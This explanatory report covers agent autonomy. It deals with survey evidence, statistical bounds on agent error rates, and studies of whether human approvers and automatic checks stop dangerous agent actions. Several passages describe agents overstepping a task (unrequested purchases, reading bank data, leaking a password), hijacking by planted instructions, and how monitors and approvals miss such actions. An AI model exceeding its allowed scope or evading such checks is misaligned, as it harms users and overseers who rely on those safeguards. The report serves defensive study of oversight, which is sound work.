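Pan and colleagues interpret these limits as a deliberate choice to trade capability for control, and think human involvement may last as a design principle. But 38% of respondents ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their greatest challenge, so some of the limits may reflect what agents could not yet do reliably in 2025. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, and the researchers warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates for all agents.

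LangChain's slightly later survey found that, among organisations that evaluated their agents, about 60% used human review and 53% used models as judges. Newer data suggest that at least the limit on steps is loosening for programming agents. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) examined 7,581 code changes proposed by GitHub's agent, and 58% involved no human intervention. When people did intervene, the agent's next stretch of work was about 21 iterations shorter than the one before, so the earlier stretches must typically have been longer than 21 iterations. The project could still refuse each change, and an agent can take fifty steps inside a task and remain bounded if someone checks the output.

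Developers seem to want such bounds themselves. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of programming agents in August and September 2026 about what would make them grant more autonomy. In more than half of the responses, users asked for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. However, the autonomy users granted varied more between developers than between activities, so habit and temperament may explain some limits better than the task does. The sample wasn't representative of developers.

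Large companies are cautious as well. In a survey by the trade publisher PYMNTS, 89% of large US companies used agents, but 78% would let them do no more than read company directories. Only 20% would let agents complete tasks, with or without approval. A Deloitte survey of 501 executives, reported by the Russian business magazine Инк, found that only about 15% had coordinated several agents on a large scale. Companies were expanding their use of agents mainly in low-risk, repetitive work with a quick payback, such as customer support.

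### Fewer agents with a clearer purpose

*Fortune* interviewed four of the companies that ranked highest for agents in its 2026 survey. *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) describes how Kyndryl, a technology services company, spent its first year counting agents. Its chief information officer, Kim Basile, decided that she learned little from the count and turned to the business processes instead. Salesforce cut back from hundreds of agents to a few from which it expected specific benefits. "We chased too much all at once," said Andy White, who oversees the company's use of its own products.

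The mining company Freeport-McMoRan was selective from the beginning, looking for high-volume, labor-intensive work that depended on the kinds of data agents handle well. It is now introducing agents in about ten areas. The most successful use is processing sales invoices, which are complicated because the price depends on the by-products in each load of material. In six months, the company used agents to process about $500 million in invoices for one product line. Each process has its own measures of success so that managers don't fool themselves about how well the agents work.

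Adobe redesigned its internal help desk, which serves more than 30,000 employees, around agents. It judged the result partly by how fast the help desk closed requests, but Toni Vanwinkle, an Adobe vice president, also wants to know what the saved time led to, such as whether a salesperson won a client.

These companies narrowed their agents' purposes, which is different from narrowing their permissions. White says Salesforce has agents at work in every department, and Freeport-McMoRan plans to extend its invoice agents to other products. The accounts come from the companies themselves, two of which sell agents, and Freeport-McMoRan gave no figure for its savings. They are better evidence for choosing tasks carefully than for keeping human approval. Careful choice may matter a good deal, since Estrada (2026) reported in *The companies getting the most from AI* that only 37% of companies in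 a McKinsey survey had seen AI affect their bottom line.

### A test for when to stop

A team can decide whether to give an agent a new task, or more authority over an old one, by comparing the cost of checking an output with the value of the task. It needs five figures per output: the value of the finished work (V), the cost of running the agent (R), the cost of a proper check (C), the chance that an output is wrong (p) and the average loss if a wrong output is used (L). If staff check everything, the gain is V − R − C, assuming they catch the errors. If nobody checks, the gain is V − R − pL. If neither gain is positive, the team should stop expanding the agent's work.

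Suppose the retailer pays its support staff 30 dollars an hour, or 50 cents a minute. It is considering having the agent propose decisions on damaged furniture, and compares those cases with the small refunds. All the figures are invented.

| Per output | Small refund | Damaged furniture |
|---|---|---|
| Value: staff time the finished work replaces | $3.00 (6 minutes) | $10.00 (20 minutes) |
| Running the agent | $0.10 | $0.60 |
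| Checking properly | $1.00 (2 minutes) | $9.50 (19 minutes) |
| Expected loss without a check | $0.12 (1 in 200, at $24) | $15.00 (1 in 10, at $150) |
| Gain if staff check everything | $1.90 | −$0.10 |
| Gain if nobody checks | $2.78 | −$5.60 |

Using the agent for small refunds is worthwhile with or without approval, and slightly more so without. Having staff read one in twenty would cost only five cents per refund. The furniture decisions fail the test because an approver has to study the photographs, the carrier's record and the assembly instructions to check one, which is nearly as much work as making the decision herself.

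The calculation leaves out serious errors, which the team won't accept in exchange for savings. If an unchecked output could cause a serious error, the team can't use the last row unless another safeguard, such as a rule in the payment system, prevents that error.

The team also doesn't know the chance of an error, p, until somebody has checked a sample. If the right answer won't be known for months, the team can only guess at p until then, and it should not drop the check based on a guess.

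Teams easily underestimate the effort of checking an agent's work, so it's worth timing. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which programmers who used Copilot spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions. In their own survey, most developers said that agents had reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding.

Agents can run with less supervision when software can check their work. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes agents that develop models for recommendation systems. Each candidate model is scored automatically, so the agents keep running while an engineer steers them occasionally. But the engineers found that one score, based on clicks, rewarded results that were trivially easy to predict, and they had to change it. An automatic check can give thousands of wrong scores before anyone reviews it.

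### Getting better within the same bounds

The retailer can still use the agent for furniture claims, but the team narrows the task to preparing a file for the person who decides each claim. The agent gathers the photographs, the order, the carrier's record and the relevant policy, work that takes up 12 of the 20 minutes staff spend on each claim. The agent's authority stays the same over the following year, although nearly everything else changes.

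| Measure | At the start | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the evaluation set | 40 | 260 |
| Files that staff correct | 18% | 5% |
| Time to check a file | 9 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Running cost per file | $0.60 | $0.20 |
| Time to return to the previous version | One day | Ten minutes |

Each correction became an evaluation task, so the team stopped reintroducing old mistakes. Checking became faster because every statement in the file now links to its source. The running cost fell when the team gave the carrier's records to a smaller model. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed did the same with simple subtasks. Recovery became faster because the team keeps the previous version ready to run.

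Each finished file saves $6.00 of staff time. At the start, checking and running costs were $5.10 per claim, which left a gain of $0.90. After a year, they were $2.20, which left $3.80. The gain more than quadrupled, but a maturity scale that measures autonomy would show no progress because the agent still can't make payments.

### The reply from those who would expand

People who favour expansion can accept the test but expect its figures to change. If a new model made one wrong furniture decision in 100 instead of one in ten, the expected loss would fall from 15 dollars to 1.50 dollars, and the retailer would gain 7.90 dollars from each unchecked decision. The task would then pass the test without any improvement in how staff check it. A team that set its bounds two models ago may be paying people to do work that an agent could now do well.

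There are signs of such waste. Anthropic has reported that users grant its models less autonomy than the models can handle, though it has an interest in saying so. Pan and colleagues interviewed teams that were using models from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, and better models have since been released. According to Datadog, 22% of organisations in its data were still using the older GPT-4o in March 2026.

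The other argument for expansion is that human checking can't keep up with what agents produce. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues concede that review gets harder to scale as output grows, and mention a backlog of 100,000 tickets that no individual could keep in mind. If an agent's output grows tenfold, a team that insists on reading all of it will either fall behind or read carelessly. Advocates of expansion would therefore replace much of the reading with automatic checks.

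Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* reports that 57% of organisations use agents for multi-stage work and 81% plan more complex uses this year. Инк reports that Cisco wants 70% of its products to be written entirely by AI by the end of 2027, but also lets managers switch off an agent that brings no return. Anthropic profits from plans like these, which show companies' confidence in agents but not whether the agents will do good work.

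Better models don't close the verification gap by themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents could do the work before anyone had found an easy way to judge it. They reviewed literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers with almost no human help. They did more of the engineering than the survey respondents had expected, but an expert who read one of the papers called its conclusion "a huge leap" from limited experiments.

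A bound needs a review date. The retailer can repeat the test whenever it considers a new model, without paying 9.50 dollars for each check. It already has last year's furniture claims and the decisions staff made on them, so it can run the new model on those claims and examine only the disagreements. When it tries this on 300 old claims, the new model gets 21 wrong. That is 7%, or an expected loss of 10.50 dollars per claim, which is still more than the decision is worth, so the agent goes on preparing files.

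## What a period without serious errors proves

The new model got 21 of the 300 furniture claims wrong, so the retailer could estimate how often it would make mistakes on such claims. The refund agent's first period is harder to interpret because it contains 2,000 proposals and no serious errors. The observed error rate is zero, but the true rate is probably higher. A more useful figure is the highest error rate that could plausibly have produced that result.

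### The rule of three

Suppose each proposal has the same chance, p, of containing a serious error, whatever happens in the others. The chance that one proposal is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that n proposals in a row are clean is (1 − p)^n. If p is high, a long clean record takes a lot of luck. Statisticians often draw the line at luck that comes up one time in twenty, so they look for the p at which

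(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the error rate after n clean runs, is about 3/n. This result is called the "rule of three".

For 2,000 proposals without a serious error, the upper bound on the serious error rate is 0.15%. If the retailer opens the agent to all its customers and it makes 40,000 proposals a month, that rate would mean 60 serious errors a month. The true rate may be far lower, but the retailer can't rule out 60 based on its record so far. An agent that would make 14 serious errors a month at that volume would have an even chance of getting through its first 2,000 proposals without one.

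A team can also use the rule to work out how many clean runs it needs. Showing that the rate of serious errors is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. An agent making 500 proposals a day would need two months to produce that many, and staff would spend 1,000 hours checking them at two minutes each. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean runs.

A reported zero means little without the number of runs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines how AI developers report such results and points out that "0%" with no denominator or rounding rule doesn't even establish that there were no failures. A supplier that rounds to whole percentages could report 0% for an agent that makes four serious errors in 1,000 runs. At the retailer's planned volume, that rate would mean 160 serious errors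 a month.

### When the record contains an error

If the team finds one serious error, it looks for the error rate p at which n runs would have a 5% chance of producing at most one error. The error could have happened in any of the n runs, so the equation becomes (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05, which gives a p of about 4.7/n.

| Serious errors found | Upper bound on the rate | After 2,000 proposals | Errors a month at that rate (40,000 proposals) | Runs needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
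|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.15% | 60 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.24% | 95 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 0.31% | 126 | 63,000 |

Each failure raises the required number of runs in much the same way for easier targets. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing machine-learning systems, requires 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence.

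After an error, the team will probably fix the cause and want to restart the count. But if it can restart as often as it likes, almost any agent will eventually pass. An agent that makes 1.5 serious errors per 1,000 proposals would need about 12,700 proposals, on average, to produce 2,000 clean ones in a row, which would take less than four weeks at 500 a day. The retailer should therefore keep the earlier errors in its report and restart the count only if it can show that the fix removed their cause.

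### The same calculation for cars

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), used this formula to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. In 2013, the United States had about 1.09 traffic deaths for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

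That is the best case. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet, even if the developers accepted a one-in-five chance of missing the improvement. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't prove the cars safe before release.

Their result shows how much driving it takes to demonstrate safety, not how dangerous the cars are. It assumes every mile carries the same risk and leaves out anything the developers know from designing and testing the cars. The refund agent is easier to assess because it completes 500 tasks a day and the retailer can tolerate a much higher error rate than one in 100 million. But a bank whose agent makes large transfers might have a target error rate closer to the one for cars, with far fewer transfers to learn from.

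### Which proposals count

The n in 3/n is the number of runs that somebody has properly checked. Suppose the agent has paid 20,000 small refunds by itself, and staff have checked a random 1,000 of them without finding a serious error. The bound is then 0.3%. If the team used all 20,000 in the formula, it would get 0.015% and overlook the possibility that about 60 of those refunds went wrong.

Even checked runs are weaker evidence if reviewers miss errors. If reviewers notice a share d of the serious errors, the chance of a clean-looking record is (1 − dp)^n, and the bound rises to 3/(dn). If the retailer's approvers notice half, the bound after 2,000 proposals is 0.3%, or 120 errors a month at the planned volume. The approvers corrected only 3 of the 41 overpaid shirt refunds. If they were equally bad at noticing refunds to the wrong account, the bound would be about 2%. They may notice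 a wrong name more easily than a missed discount, but the retailer would have to measure d to know.

The retailer's rule of counting errors that staff stopped also greatly changes the bound. Suppose staff had stopped four refunds to the wrong person during the first period. The 1,996 approved refunds would include no serious errors, giving an upper bound of 0.15%. The full 2,000 proposals would include four, a rate of 0.2% with an upper bound of 0.46%. If the retailer then removed approval at 40,000 proposals a month, it should expect about 80 serious errors a month and couldn't rule out 180.

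*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a scheme in which an agent may act alone after an unbroken run of approved actions. The paper acknowledges that such a run may be evidence about the reviewer rather than the agent.

The automatic checks will stay in place after the retailer removes human approval. To predict harm after that change, the retailer should count the errors that get past the automatic checks, including those the approvers catch. It should still log what the automatic checks block. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that test reports include prohibited actions that the agent attempted and the software stopped.

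### How much to expand at once

The rule of three bounds the rate of serious errors, but the retailer's managers want to know how likely the next month is to pass without one. To calculate that, they need a "prior", a belief about the error rate before any data arrive. The simplest is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

After n clean runs, the plausibility of each rate is proportional to (1 − p)^n, so low rates have gained on high ones. For any given rate, the chance that the next m runs are also clean is (1 − p)^m. Averaging this over all the rates, weighted by their plausibility, means dividing the integral of (1 − p)^(n+m), which is 1/(n + m + 1), by the integral of (1 − p)^n, which is 1/(n + 1). The result is

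(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 2,000 clean proposals, the chance that the next 200 are clean is 2,001/2,201, or 91%. The chance is 50% for the next 2,000 and less than 5% for the next 40,000.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same result for software that runs continuously. If the software has worked without failure for some time and the observer knows nothing else about it, it has an even chance of working for as long again. Rules for civil aircraft required less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. An observer who relied on testing alone would have to watch the software run without failure for a billion hours to believe it had an even chance of lasting another billion.

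Littlewood and Strigini then asked how much prior confidence would make up for a short test. In one of their examples, an observer sees software run for 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have given it a 46% chance before the test, so the test added only four percentage points. They showed that nobody could demonstrate such extreme reliability by testing, though the software might still have it. Their calculation assumes that failures occur at a constant rate and that the test conditions match real use.

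A uniform prior is too pessimistic for an agent that has passed its tests, since it gives even odds that more than half of the agent's proposals contain a serious error. But any other prior is open to argument. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reduces the argument to one number, the probability that the system has no dangerous faults. The assessor states only that probability, and the method assumes the worst about every other possible error rate. The last two rows below apply this method to the retailer.

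| Belief before the first period | Next 200 clean | Next 2,000 clean | Next 40,000 clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every error rate is equally likely | 91% | 50% | 5% |
| 50% chance that the agent can't make a serious error | At least 97% | At least 83% | At least 56% |
| 90% chance that the agent can't make a serious error | At least 99% | At least 97% | At least 92% |

The three beliefs give similar answers for 200 proposals but very different ones for 40,000. Even in the last row, the 92% mostly reflects prior confidence, because someone who began 90% sure gained only two percentage points from 2,000 clean proposals.

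Whether anyone can justify such a prior depends on the error. Bishop and colleagues don't expect it for complex machine-learning software driving a car in traffic, but they consider it plausible for a simple safety system in a controlled place such as a mine. If the retailer's payment system can refund only the card that paid, it is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly, and it prevents most refunds to the wrong person. No comparable system prevents the agent from revealing someone else's order when it writes a reply in its own words.

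Small doubts about a system's reliability can also greatly increase its estimated risk. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) imagines an assessor who is 90% sure that a system fails only once in ten million missions. If the assessor is wrong, it fails once in a hundred. The overall risk of failure is then about one in a thousand per mission, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt.

Bishop and colleagues turn their calculation into a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation for which confidence stays above a chosen level. With a 50% prior, 2,000 clean proposals support 95% confidence in the next 400. With an 82% prior, they support the next 2,000, and with 92%, the next 10,000. Each clean stretch extends the horizon, so a team can expand in steps. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how trust in a new type of aircraft grows in similar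 steps. Flight tests may justify six months of operation with a small fleet, even though they can't show that the aircraft will fly safely for decades. Those six months then help justify the next six with a larger fleet.

Growth uses up the horizon faster. The retailer's next 2,000 proposals would take four days at 500 a day but only a day and a half at 40,000 a month. Bishop and colleagues calculate this effect for a fleet that grows at a constant rate. The amount of past operation then rises with the square of time, so a horizon of k times the past operation lasts only √(k + 1) − 1 times as long as the fleet has been running, or 1.45 times as long if k is 5. The retailer should therefore set its next step by the number of proposals, not by the calendar.

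A single serious error proves that the agent has at least one dangerous fault, which removes all the confidence based on the possibility that it had none. The method therefore suits only errors that the team expects never to see.

### Where agents break the assumptions

These calculations assume that runs are independent, that future work resembles past work, that nobody is looking for weaknesses, and that the agent stays the same. Each assumption is doubtful for the refund agent.

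Runs are often correlated. If a carrier loses a lorry and 200 customers complain on the same day, the agent handles nearly the same case 200 times. In the extreme, if the first 2,000 proposals came in 100 groups of 20 that always succeed or fail together, the retailer would have only 100 independent observations, and the bound would be 3%. Similarly, a team that runs one test 1,000 times learns very little about how the agent would do on other tests. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of the risks of workplace agents, derives many test cases from 76 source tasks, so when it calculates margins of error, its resampling keeps or drops all the cases from one task together.

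An agent may also give different results on the same case. Suppose it passes 90% of its test runs. It might always pass 90 tasks out of 100 and always fail the other ten, in which case the team can keep those ten away from it. Or it might pass each task nine times out of ten, in which case it could mishandle a complaint today that it handled correctly yesterday. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore reports the share of tasks that succeed on every attempt as well as the average success rate.

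*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores this consistency by running each task several times, calculating (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed, and averaging the results over all tasks. The first agent would score 1 and the second 0.64. The paper also measures how agents cope with reworded requests, failed tools and changed date formats, whether an agent's confidence matches its results, and how often and how badly it breaks rules. Across 15 models released over about two years and tested on two benchmarks, reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose more. Newer models may do better, but a team can't assume that when its agent's average score rises, its reliability rises as much.

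Rabanser and colleagues leave rule violations out of their overall score and treat safety as a separate limit, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look good on average. The retailer's list of serious errors is the same kind of limit.

The mix of tasks can also shift. Suppose only 12 of the first 2,000 proposals concerned disputed orders, all without a serious error. The upper bound for those orders alone is 22%. There is no bound for furniture, which the agent has never handled. If disputed orders make up the same share of 40,000 proposals a month, there will be 240 of them, and up to 53 could go seriously wrong. Adding a second country with more disputes would increase that number, even if the agent hadn't changed.

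A clean record in one setting is only weak evidence of safety in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has completed 200 scenarios without failure in a new setting. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises cautious confidence in its safety from 84% to about 90%, after which further old evidence hardly matters. The new setting in that example had fewer adverse scenarios than the old one, whereas a retailer usually moves from easy cases to harder ones.

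A team can't assume that an agent's error rate will stay stable when people may attack it. Once a customer finds a message that makes the agent issue an undeserved refund, the number of bad refunds could go from zero to hundreds a day without any change in the agent.

Finally, switching an agent to a new model can invalidate its earlier record. Bishop and colleagues would let a team carry evidence over if it can show convincingly that the change didn't reduce safety. This is hard to show for a new model, and even for a small repair, as the retailer learned when its fix for discounts left out postage.

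Repairs also bring diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining faults cause failures less often and take longer to find. A sharp drop in the refund agent's errors after the first few fixes therefore doesn't mean the next few will help as much.

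### What can supplement a short record

Targeted tests can supply cases that ordinary work rarely produces. If the retailer writes 300 varied tasks about disputed orders and the agent makes no serious error on any of them, the bound for such orders falls from 22% to 1%. At 240 disputed orders a month, that means two or three possible serious errors instead of 53. At the first period's rate, it would take 50,000 proposals to see 300 disputed orders. The 1% bound applies to real disputes only if the test tasks resemble them.

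Tests with hostile messages are weaker evidence in this respect because attackers can try something that isn't in the set, but the tests are still a good way to find holes. Littlewood and Strigini said much the same about software stress tests, which they considered more useful for finding faults than for measuring reliability.

A team can't write tests for a kind of failure it hasn't thought of, but it can estimate how likely it is to meet one. The Good–Turing method divides the number of kinds of failure that have appeared exactly once by the number of runs. If the retailer has read 100 random traces and found four kinds of failure that appeared only once, there is about a 4% chance that the next trace contains a new kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) derives an upper bound on this chance that stays valid however often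 the team looks at its results. An ordinary bound is valid only at a sample size chosen beforehand, so a team can't rely on one if it checks every Friday and expands after the first good result. On a set of agent traces, the new bound was also tighter than two bounds based on Good–Turing.

Experience with earlier agents helps too, but less than an engineering department might think. Littlewood and Strigini apply the same arithmetic to development methods. If a company has used a method n times and every product met its target, there is an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance that the next one will too, starting from a uniform prior. After five safe agents, the chance that the sixth will be safe is 86%, provided it is similar to the others. This weakens the case for giving a new agent wide authority because the organisation has reached a high level of maturity.

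Limits on the size of a loss work whatever the error rate is. If 60 small refunds a month went to the wrong people, the 50-dollar limit would keep the monthly loss below 3,000 dollars. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing systems so that they don't depend on extremely reliable software. They cite British nuclear guidelines that barred assessors from assuming safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection had to have separate safety mechanisms. But a money limit doesn't protect a customer if the agent reveals her order to her husband.

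Near misses are the other substitute for a long record, because they happen more often than the errors they resemble. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, an email discussion of the RAND report, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Driverless cars would still have the seat belts and airbags that stop many crashes from becoming fatal. He estimated that a million miles would then be enough, or one year for 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016) replied that this held only if the cars encountered the same conditions as human drivers, and as often.

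For the retailer, a near miss might be a run in which the agent opens another customer's order, notices the wrong name and goes back. Suppose 20 of the first 2,000 traces contain one. If a change to the order search brings that down to five in the next 2,000, the team has good evidence of an improvement, even though the number of serious errors was zero both times. The team can't use the 20 near misses to estimate how many serious errors to expect, because nobody knows how often the agent would fail to notice the wrong name. The comparison also leaves out errors that start differently. For example, if two customers share an email address, the agent can open the right order and still send the reply to the wrong person.

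## Whether people who approve actions catch mistakes

The retailer relies on its approvers to stop a reply like that before it goes out, but those approvers let through 38 of 41 overpaid shirt refunds. Teams disagree about how much to trust approvers. Some would keep approval as a safeguard until the agent has proved itself, because a person can notice a problem that nobody thought to write a rule for. Others think approval becomes less reliable with every prompt, so a team that keeps asking people to approve things ends up with no real safeguard.

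Wu and colleagues distinguish reviewing an agent's output from approving its actions, because the effects of an action may never appear in the output. For example, a programming agent could write good code but send a password to an outside server while doing so. Researchers know little about whether people who review output carefully also approve actions carefully, so evidence about code review is only a rough guide to how people approve actions such as payments.

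### What experienced users do instead of approving

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions. Some are Claude Code sessions, which the company can follow from start to finish. The rest are single tool calls, including a sample of nearly a million, by agents that customers have built on Anthropic's models. For Claude Code, the study counts turns. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

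Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. It advises against rules that require a person to approve every action, because it expects such rules to cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

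These figures may have other explanations. People who distrust the agent may quit long before their 750th session, so the experienced group could have been more trusting from the start. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, and part of the rise may come from users discovering the setting that turns those requests off. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

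Users don't always interrupt an agent because they caught a mistake. In about 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Even the experienced users let about nine in ten turns run without interrupting.

Anthropic also claims that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". The longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew steadily across model releases, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is decent evidence that people can leave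 agents alone for longer and still get useful work, but much weaker evidence about rare, serious errors. Anthropic used Claude to judge which tasks had succeeded.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

In August, Anthropic published more direct evidence against routine approval. Claude Code users approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of plans. This doesn't settle whether people stop dangerous actions, because most requests are probably harmless and a careful person would approve those too. Finding out requires a test in which people are shown dangerous actions.

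Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew only that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them. Partway through the session, each tester was asked to approve one clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction.

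| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the automatic check blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Having a person review the commands that the check let through would therefore have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943. Adding a human approver to an automatic check helps little if both miss the same things.

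Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who clicked through quickly may have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner. Fatigue can't be the main problem, and shorter shifts would not have fixed it, because testers who were still fresh approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

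People may miss mistakes partly because of what approval prompts show them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. For instance, approving an ordinary-looking setup script authorises whatever code it contains. The paper concludes that too many such prompts drive people to approve everything.

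### What the vendor's figures leave open

Anthropic sells the agent, commissioned the test and used the result to justify a new default, so independent replication would be very useful. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they may have been less careful than on their own projects, or more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them.

A team also needs to know how often a check blocks harmless actions, since a check that blocked everything would stop 100% of dangerous commands. Anthropic's figure for harmless actions comes from its earlier test, which used different material. The 89% figure applies to clearly dangerous commands. The check did worse on the less clear-cut actions in the earlier test, missing 17% of them.

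Anthropic's other comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded the severity of harm in each session from 0 to 10, and also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A grade of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm graded 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

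These percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions behind them. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the system flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 in auto mode. If 63 of the first group and 72 of the second were harmful, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode had more harmful sessions. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the published figures don't rule it out.

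The users differ as well. A programmer with access to a live database has good reason to keep approval switched on, and more opportunities to damage it. A fair comparison would assign people to each mode at random.

Anthropic also had outsiders test the automatic check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic cases. The check missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack agents with planted instructions, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no check, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. As Anthropic describes them, neither test involved human approvers.

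Together, the August findings are strong evidence that programmers' approval of individual commands is a poor safeguard. They are weaker evidence about approvals by a support worker who sees a name and a sum of money. Anthropic has since announced that auto mode will become the default in most Claude apps, though all of Anthropic's figures come from Claude Code.

### Two experiments without a vendor

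Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks each and an agent to do them with. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it contained a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the other two, the defect was silent, meaning the code passed the checks but broke a requirement. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

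Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a team can't identify bad approvals by asking approvers how certain they are.

Knowing the subject helped people catch mistakes, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Self-described beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but only six people were beginners and seven were advanced. The retailer would do better to give approvals to someone who knows the refund policy than to someone who has used the agent for months.

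A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Participants also improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after Dissanayake and colleagues showed them their results. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

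The other experiment is closer to the retailer's situation because it involved everyday actions and people from outside the software industry. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, calendar entries and a trip to the airport. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

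People who reviewed all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the seven that should have been blocked. A second group reviewed only ten actions picked out by a model, including all seven, and blocked 53.9% of the seven. Seeing fewer prompts didn't make people more alert in this session, but it lasted only about 11 minutes, which may be too short for anyone to get tired.

The third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting, and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later, and they approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, the group blocked only 97 of 245 unrequested actions (40%). Yan points out that someone who always chooses "ask" has expressed a preference but hasn't decided anything.

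| Experiment | Who approved | What they should have stopped | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command each | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Two silent defects each | 39% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside software | Seven unrequested actions each | 59.6% |

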